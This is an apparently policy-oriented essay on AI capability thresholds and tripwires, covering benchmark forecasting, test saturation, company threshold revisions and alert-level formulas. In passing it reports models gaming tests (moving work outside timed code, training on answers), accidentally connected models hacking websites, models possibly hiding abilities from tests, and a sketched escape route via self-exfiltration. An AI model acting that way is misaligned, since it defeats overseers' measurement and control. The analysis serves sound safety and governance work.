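| 4 July 2026: agents' activity makes a shared service fail | Hugging Face breach | 7 days | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
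| 7 August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Critical rating on 1 September, release on 3 September | 25 days to the rating, 27 to release | Some work paused, security tightened, strongest abilities restricted |

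## Why tests can miss a dangerous AI capability

Most of the AI alarms of 2025 and 2026 relied on test results. But safeguards take time to build, so a company also has to estimate what its next model will be able to do, mostly by extrapolating from earlier ones. That estimate may be too low if the new model is well ahead of the trend, and a test may understate what an existing model can do.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

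A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. To extrapolate, they first put many benchmarks on one scale by estimating a capability *c* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each benchmark. In the usual form of this method, a model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (*c* − *d*))),

where *s* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The common scale lets researchers compare two models that took different benchmarks. They then plot capability against release date, draw a line through the best models and extend it.

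Researchers have disagreed about whether trends across smaller language models can predict what larger ones will be able to do. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were almost absent in smaller models and rose sharply in larger ones. They called these abilities *emergent* because the smaller models' results gave no sign of them. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden leap.

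Both sides were partly right, as a cyberattack with 20 independent steps illustrates. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Someone who counts completed steps can see the improvement coming, but most of the damage may depend on completing the whole attack. Tests that give credit for partial progress should therefore be better leading indicators than tests that record only success or failure.

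The best recent evidence of a jump concerns cyberattacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most measure *exploit development*, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmarks include hacking puzzles, simulated company networks and real flaws in web browsers, and only one focuses on defense. Epoch took the scores from public leaderboards, companies' reports and sometimes published charts. It also corrected for tasks that no model could solve. For example, one benchmark contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the required attack, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

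Epoch compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A jump of 7 months can leave a company no time to prepare. A company that relied on the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in November 2026. If it needed six months to prepare, it would have started in May, a month after the model reached Anthropic's partners.

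Nobody could have calculated that figure when Mythos Preview came out. The model first looked similar to GPT-5.5 because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them, and some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder benchmarks. Like revised economic data, an index can look more informative in hindsight than it was when people had to make decisions.

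Anthropic found a similar acceleration in its general index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it chose as the turning point. To check whether every new model looks like a jump at first, Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. It still judged Mythos Preview to be above the earlier trend, but with large error bars.

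Forecasts of general software skills have run into the same problem. METR, a research group that tests how well AI systems work independently, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the best model's time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

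METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours for one model and 12 hours for another released two and a half months later. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so that increase should have taken about eight months. But few of METR's tasks were hard enough for the newer model, and the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old rate, reaching that range from 5 hours would take anywhere from a few weeks to about two years, so the test could not establish whether the model was ahead of the trend.

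Extrapolation can also make models look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark task, so relying on benchmarks alone could trigger a threshold for automated research too early. This objection is probably weaker for cyberattacks, because several cyberattack benchmarks use flaws in real software.

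### Saturation and ambiguity

The formula for benchmark scores also explains *saturation*, the point at which models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. If *s* is 1, a model level with a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%. But a model three units above scores 95%, and a model four units above scores 98%. On a 40-task benchmark, that last difference is about one task, so one grading error could hide it.

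Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a 40-task hacking benchmark, on all ten attempts. Anthropic had also found that its graders were marking some correct answers as wrong.

Most of the hard evidence about automated AI research disappeared when the tests became too easy. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks as *rule-out* tests, because a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. Passing them proves far less, because the tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike most research. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so they no longer gave evidence either way.

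Anthropic then relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy. He concluded from talking to staff and watching their work that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

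Insiders' opinions are evidence, but they can be wrong in either direction. In the first weeks of use, some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that turned out to be smaller on inspection. Bank supervision also gives a reason for caution, because examiners were worse than a simple model based on banks' accounts at predicting failures more than a year ahead.

METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a similar survey about Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed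 if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. The absence of public reports can be observed only after a release, so it can't serve as an early warning.

More decisive studies, such as Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk, are slow. Even the shorter expert reviews and human trials for Mythos Preview took too long to run on the final model, so they used an earlier version. Automated tests suggested that the two versions were about equally capable.

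By autumn 2026, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause.

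In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to a report carried by Webull. In early November, the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

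METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so the measurement cannot show whether the company has crossed it.

Another source of disagreement is how to convert researchers' productivity into overall progress. Discovering better training methods takes both research labor, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*E* × *L*). If *E* stays the same, discovering methods *k* times faster takes *k*² times as much labor. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires discovering methods about 2 to 3 times faster, which takes 4 to 9 times the labor. As the easier discoveries run out,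 the figure may rise to about 10.

The same survey answer can be alarming or reassuring, depending on how large a reported productivity gain it takes to double progress. Anthropic's staff now informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is enough by Cotra's estimate. But in April, when they reported about 4 times, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that figure, or about 40, which is far above the current 12.

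*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Risk assessments still depend heavily on measuring models' abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misbehaving models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

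### Scores that are too low

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task in a different setup. The software that gives a model tools and manages its work can make a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to make a program run faster. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software, which is below the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version, which is well above the 40-hour mark.

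Tests can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. Outside testers limited how much text Mythos Preview could read and write while it attacked simulated networks, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit. Improvement right up to the limit is the clearest sign that a score is too low. If results level off as the limit is raised, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least with those tools.

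The number of attempts can change a result just as much. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. According to Epoch, OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts on its simulated networks, while the security company Irregular reports the average success rate of single attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a low average may be falsely reassuring.

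Ordinary mistakes also lower scores. Anthropic found that its tests had given some models only a fifth of the working memory they could use. When it repeated the tests for Opus 4.6, its conclusions did not change. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws. Anthropic suspects that the model had identified those two as promising and focused on them but could not exploit them. Its score on the full test therefore understated what it could do with the other flaws.

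Models may also recognize that they are in a test, or underperform on purpose.

Some errors make scores too high. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one task it moved the work outside the part of the program that the graders timed, and in another it trained on the answers. Both are examples of Goodhart's law. Anthropic excluded the runs it identified as cheating, and people checked the highest scores by hand. People have an obvious reason to look closely at a surprisingly good score, but they may attribute a disappointing one to a weak model.

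### Ability is only part of the danger

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but harm also depends on what it tends to do, how much access it has and what its users want. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far, but also as probably the one that poses the most risk from misbehavior. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner would because clients hire the expert for harder climbs.

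Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and causes serious damage in 1% of those cases. A newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, but causes serious damage in 20% of those cases. The newer model is twice as likely to cause serious damage on any given task. If people also trust it with ten times as many tasks, the total risk is 20 times as high. A test of ability alone or of behavior alone would miss part of this increase.

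Rare behavior is especially hard to find before release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, models in one of Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 2% chance of including at least one hack. Anthropic found the three cases only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face breach.

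A threshold can also work as intended while the safeguards fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the weapons filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The model's rating was the same with or without the filters. The danger depended on whether any contractors wanted help with weapons, which a capability test cannot measure.

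Spending can matter as much as ability. After Mythos Preview became available to selected partners, the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organizations rose by 142% in April and 262% in May, compared with 2025. Greater ability may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use. Epoch suggests that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Attackers' success would similarly depend on their budgets as well as on the model.

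### Why training compute is a weaker guide

Some rules avoid testing and use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone designs a test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company warned that dangerous models may need less compute in future, in which case a threshold based on ability might make more sense.

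Training compute has become a less informative measure of capability because capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and efficiency triples every year. The same ability would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. A limit fixed at 10²⁵ would then miss models well above the danger level. Training compute also leaves out the tools and computing power that people give a model after training, which can raise its performance considerably.

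Training compute is still useful for deciding which companies must test their models, which is how Anthropic's proposal uses it, but it is a poor guide to which of two large models is more dangerous.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a line

A company can avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold by deciding that it has not crossed it. Ambiguous evidence makes this easier, because an honest expert could reach the same conclusion. Banks faced a similar temptation when they estimated their own risks.

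Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in 2026, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Wording in April | Wording by August | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling it | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause | The old version was hard to put into practice |
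| New chemical and biological weapons | AI could "significantly help" capable groups to make them | AI could substitute for scarce human expertise | The old version, read literally, did not match the danger it was meant to cover |

The second change is more troubling. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the "significant help" its policy described, because they made such groups more productive in general. It argued that this was not the danger it had in mind, and that its higher weapons threshold would be pointless if it covered the same abilities as the lower one. It said it would probably revise the wording, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold. The argument is reasonable, but the company decided what the rule meant after a model had arguably crossed it, and Mowshowitz worries that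 the new wording leaves out other ways AI could help.

The research threshold requires only a "plausible" link to AI, which makes it easier to cross in one respect, and METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it. It is therefore too simple to say that the company changed the threshold to stay below it.

Companies sometimes report their own bad news too, as OpenAI did with Astra. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz expects companies to act on obvious dangers even when no threshold requires it, but to find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. He accepts that companies must be able to relax a rule that proves too strict, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants a much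 higher standard of evidence for relaxing one, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

Outside reviewers can reduce the problem, but they usually need the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can strongly influence when outsiders test their models, what those outsiders examine and what they publish.

METR's access to Anthropic has varied. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. For the October review of misbehavior, it saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said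 it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind one of the year's most important findings.

If a company mostly relaxes its thresholds when a model is close to crossing them, that suggests it is changing them to suit itself. An investigator could check for this pattern, much as regulators look for banks bunched just below a limit. But Anthropic now releases or tests a major model every few months, so almost any revision will fall close to a release or test. The timing of two or three revisions is therefore weak evidence either way.

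## How to set a tripwire for dangerous AI

Many disputes over AI thresholds arose because companies had put off decisions until a model was close to the threshold. Whoever sets a tripwire can make most of these decisions in advance: which harm it guards against, what to measure, what result triggers it, what happens then, who reads the result, and what to do if the result is unclear.

### Name the harm

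*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) limits tripwires to abilities that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, may arrive fairly soon, and call for safeguards that are hard to put in place. Its threshold for damage is a real chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. California and New York set a lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

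The condition that safeguards be hard to put in place excludes many dangers. If a company can remove a danger quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the danger looks plausible, without waiting for a threshold. Karnofsky also leaves out harms that society would probably adapt to in time. For example, AI could make fraud much easier, but banks would respond to the first losses by improving their detection.

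A specific harm also makes the threshold easier to test. Two testers could interpret Google's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks very differently, because it referred to "sufficient uplift" and harm "at severe scale". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the policy of Magic, a smaller AI developer. One condition in that policy is that a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers could still disagree about "substantial", but they would know roughly what experiment to run.

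### Choose what to measure

The most direct measurement is what Karnofsky calls a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, testers might give amateurs a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Such a test is slow and expensive, so he suggests pairing it with cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. The cheaper tests, like Anthropic's rule-out tests for automated research, are informative mainly when a model fails them.

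A model that also passes the limit eval might still be unable to cause the harm outside the laboratory. But nobody would have a harder test to settle the question, so Karnofsky argues that the company should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) develops the idea of necessary skills into a scale. A *precursory capability* is a skill a model needs in order to do the dangerous thing. Suppose that to escape a company's control, a model must find its own files, get past the company's security, rent an outside server and run itself there. Separate tests would show it acquiring these skills one by one. The method depends on listing the right skills, and a model might skip a step by persuading an employee to do it. The model might also acquire the last skill much faster than the earlier ones.

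Jackson and colleagues want to combine several kinds of evidence, including tests, reports of real attacks and the state of defenses. They use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, with probabilities attached. These dependencies affect how much each piece of evidence should change the estimate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and it then passes two tests that a dangerous model is four times as likely to pass as a safe one. The chance rises to about 46% if the tests provide independent evidence, but only to about 17% if the second test repeats the first in another form.

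*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If limiting the model to trusted users reduces exposure to a tenth, the model adds $20 million.

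This makes it possible to compare companies that release similar AI models in different ways, but the comparison is only as reliable as its inputs. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their inputs for illustration, and their starting estimate of global cybercrime damage has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to justify any number for biological weapons. A company that published such a risk model would at least show outsiders which assumption its decision depended on.

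### Set the alert level

The tripwire has to go off early enough for the company to finish its safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a measured ability doubles every four months, the company tests its newest model every three months, and safeguards take four months to build.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level on the day of a test. The company learns nothing until the next test three months later, and then needs four more months for the safeguards. The ability therefore grows for seven months, which is 7/4 of a doubling period. To stay below the dangerous level until the safeguards are ready, the alert level must be

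2^(−7/4) ≈ 0.30,

or about 30% of the dangerous level. More generally, if the ability doubles every *d* months, tests are *t* months apart, safeguards take *r* months and a new model may be *j* months ahead of the trend, the alert level as a share of the dangerous level is

2^(−(*t* + *r* + *j*) / *d*).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months of growth to cover | Alert level |
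|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 30% |
| Tests every month | 5 | 42% |
| One extra month to reach a decision | 8 | 25% |
| A model 7 months ahead of the trend | 14 | 9% |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 7 | 9% |

The seven-month jump matches Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The other figures are round numbers, and anyone using the formula should replace them with their own.

If a company sets its alert level at 9% and no jump comes, the alarm sounds 11 to 14 months before the danger, and the safeguards are ready seven to ten months before anyone needs them. Testing more often or building part of the safeguards in advance may be less wasteful, because each month saved lets the company raise its alert level by about a fifth.

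The formula works only for a measurement that can meaningfully double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 100-hour tasks, the alert levels are 30 hours without a jump and about 9 hours with one. A percentage score on a benchmark can't double indefinitely, so 30% of a dangerous score isn't a useful alert level. Measurement error can also exceed the margin. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, a gap equal to nearly ten months of growth at the assumed rate.

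Companies have published little that an outsider could put into this formula. Google came closest in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power, data and better training methods, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Google would design its early tests so that a model passed them before it came within one of these intervals of a critical level.

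That margin covers the gap between tests but leaves no time to build safeguards, because a model just outside it at one test could be at the critical level by the next. Google's main answer was to pause development or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready, so the margin was long enough only if the company was willing to pause.

A margin measured in compute also lasts fewer months when progress speeds up. In an illustration in its current policy, Anthropic treats a ninefold increase in effective compute as a normal year's progress and an 81-fold increase as a year's progress at double the rate. A sixfold margin would last about ten months at the normal rate and about five at the doubled one.

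More recent policies are vaguer. Google now refers to a "safety buffer" without giving its size, though it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company keep its ordinary safeguards for a model that was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Flexible wording is partly justified, because a sixfold margin may be too small one year and too large the next. But a company could publish its current estimates of *d*, *t*, *r* and *j* and update them.

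### Fix the response

An alert level as low as 9% will produce many early or false alarms, so the response should be inexpensive. A company might test more often, start building safeguards and limit who can use the model internally. Expensive steps, such as delaying a release, need stronger evidence. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail those of the leading companies, takes a similar approach, starting with low-cost tests of general ability and adding "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

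The company should also decide what the safeguards are before it needs them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. Google reasonably explains that it can't always predict what future models will require. But the time spent designing safeguards then becomes part of the response time. If it adds two months in the example, the alert level falls from 30% to 21%.

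A promised safeguard should also be possible to build. Anthropic's old policy required strong protection against *jailbreaks*, tricks that make a model ignore its rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic would not have achieved that protection without something like the policy, because so many teams had to cooperate. The policy's next level seemed to require protecting models from theft by governments, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause. Staff had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements, and the sense of urgency disappeared.

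He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable. That is good advice for motivating engineers, but a model is no safer because the protection it needs can't be built. If nobody can build the safeguard in time, the threshold is a rule about when to stop, and the company should either write it as one or admit that it intends to continue.

### Decide who reads the result

The person who interprets a test should not be the one whose product launch depends on it. Few companies have put such a rule in writing. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the policies often left unclear who could make or veto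 the final decision. The scores are based on documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

A company that adopted the best commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new science, especially in governance, where the gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest.

Outside readers would have less reason to favor the company. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy required outside review of a risk report only if the report was significantly redacted and covered a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. Yet Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which companies' safety arguments are adequate. Apollo Research proposes that companies tell government AI safety institutes about precursory capabilities as soon as they find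 them, and that the institutes alert one another. One company's discovery could then give everyone else more warning, provided the institutes can keep the details secure.

Some alarms are too urgent to wait for outside review, so the employee on call when a test goes wrong needs the authority to stop it and clear instructions about when to do so.

### Say what happens if the result is unclear

Ambiguous results have been common, so a tripwire needs a rule for them. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can no longer show that a risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. Without a rule for this case, an unclear result usually has the same effect as a reassuring one, because work continues while people argue.

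If a safeguard is cheap, the company can treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with its weapons filters in 2025. If it is costly, the company could impose temporary limits, name the evidence that would settle the question and set a date by which a named person must decide. Anthropic's 2025 policy included part of this approach, requiring the company to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. The deadline matters because developing a better test may take longer than developing the next model.

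### Use incidents as tripwires

Real incidents can serve as tripwires without any test. Jackson and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand payment. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A company could have decided beforehand to restrict access to the relevant abilities after either kind of attack. This would avoid arguments about whether a simulated network resembled a real one.

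Incidents also persuade people who are unconvinced by test scores. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face breach, before it had rated any model Critical. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders mentioned the breach when he announced his bill.

A tripwire based on actual harm triggers only after somebody has suffered it. With a biological weapon, the first incident might be the catastrophe, so a tripwire should cover near misses too. For example, a company could require staff to stop a test on the day an agent reaches the internet from an environment that should be sealed. Most such events would lead to nothing worse, but a day's delay is short enough that many false alarms would be acceptable. The rule works only if somebody checks for these events and employees don't lose a bonus for reporting them.

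### What the policy should rest on

Even people who agree on these steps disagree about how much should depend on a threshold.

Fixed thresholds with binding actions make a company face the hard decision before a valuable model is waiting for release. They also let outsiders see when the company weakens the rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the company's abandonment of earlier commitments as a question of trust. That question arises only because the commitments were definite enough for outsiders to tell that the company had abandoned them.

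A false alarm could badly hurt the company under this design, because the company might stop for months while its competitors continued. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly see a pause on ambiguous evidence as "crying wolf", which could make them ignore the next warning. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

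Supporters of binding rules can reply that the pressure comes from letting a company judge its own model while its rivals follow different rules. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit and an oversight body could eventually enforce. Enforcement would be essential if *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is right that competition would probably undermine even perfectly specified voluntary commitments.

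Anthropic has moved toward regular assessments of overall risk. Its reports, due every three to six months, cover a model's abilities together with its behavior and the company's safeguards. They can include a danger for which no one had set a threshold. Karnofsky argues that they are also easier to write honestly, because admitting a high risk doesn't automatically stop the company's work. That limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also means that a correct one may change little. He concedes that the policy doesn't force the reports to be good, and hopes that public comparison between companies will. The schedule is another weakness, because six months could pass between reports, and an ability that doubles every four months would nearly triple in that time.

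Developers can apply safeguards by default instead of waiting for an alarm. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying some protections before a model reaches a critical level as part of its standard approach. Similarly, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on threshold assessments. Sabotage here means a model deliberately harming the work it does. A default safeguard still works if a model jumps ahead of the trend or a test understates its abilities.

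Safeguards applied by default impose a burden whether or not the model is dangerous. Filters, for example, block some legitimate researchers every day. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile when the burden is small and the potential harm is large. Security that could resist a government is much harder to justify as a default, because it might slow all of a company's work. Defaults therefore seem best at reducing the number of tripwires a company needs, leaving thresholds for the most burdensome measures.

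*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would replace companies' promises with law. It would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

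The bill also lists six "precursor" traits and would make it illegal to develop, own, fund or deploy a system with any one of them (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The best argument for such a ban is that it would bind every American developer, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless one at home. It would also apply before irreversible harm occurred. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

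The list could set off a huge number of false alarms. The sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack computers, and both abilities are on the list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies are already developing. If every leading model sets off the alarm, nobody can use it to tell which model is most dangerous.

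The sponsors could reply that these alarms are not false, because they want to stop all such development until rules exist. That position is consistent, but it relies mostly on the general pause rather than on the alarms. Once the pause ended, the agency would still need to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly". Casar has since called for a narrower bill on *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. Anterola and colleagues' proposal for automated research could help, since it involves measuring the normal rate of progress and checking whether new models break the trend. A law using it would still need an independent body to take the measurements, and would not bind developers abroad.

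### Where the comparison with banks and outages breaks down

Thousands of banks have failed, so economists can calculate how many failures an indicator missed. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale these tripwires are meant to prevent, so nobody knows how often they would miss one. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents. AI companies may not get that chance if the first serious accident is irreversible. They can learn from smaller incidents, but those may have different causes from a catastrophe, just as falls at a refinery have different causes from explosions.

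AI also changes much faster than banking. Weak earnings and expensive funding were warning signs both before 1934 and after 1959, while some hacking tests stopped distinguishing the best models within months. A test may become too easy for the best models before it has a long enough record for anyone to judge it.

A model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do, much as bank managers can manipulate their accounts. A disk drive's error count, by contrast, doesn't change because an engineer is reading it. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can always make a strong case that its models won't commit sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also warns that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety.

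In the margin example, a model that shows only half its ability hides four months of growth, so the alert level would have to fall from 30% to 15%. No alert level is low enough to catch a model that hides nearly all its ability. For that, testers would need evidence the model has less control over, such as records of its ordinary work when it had no reason to suspect a test.

An AI developer does, though, have an easier task than a bank supervisor in two respects. It can copy a model and run the same test thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, whereas nobody could rerun the week before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It also decides when to train and release its next model, so it can wait four more months if its safeguards need them. Bank supervisors can't ask depositors to wait while they finish a downgrade.
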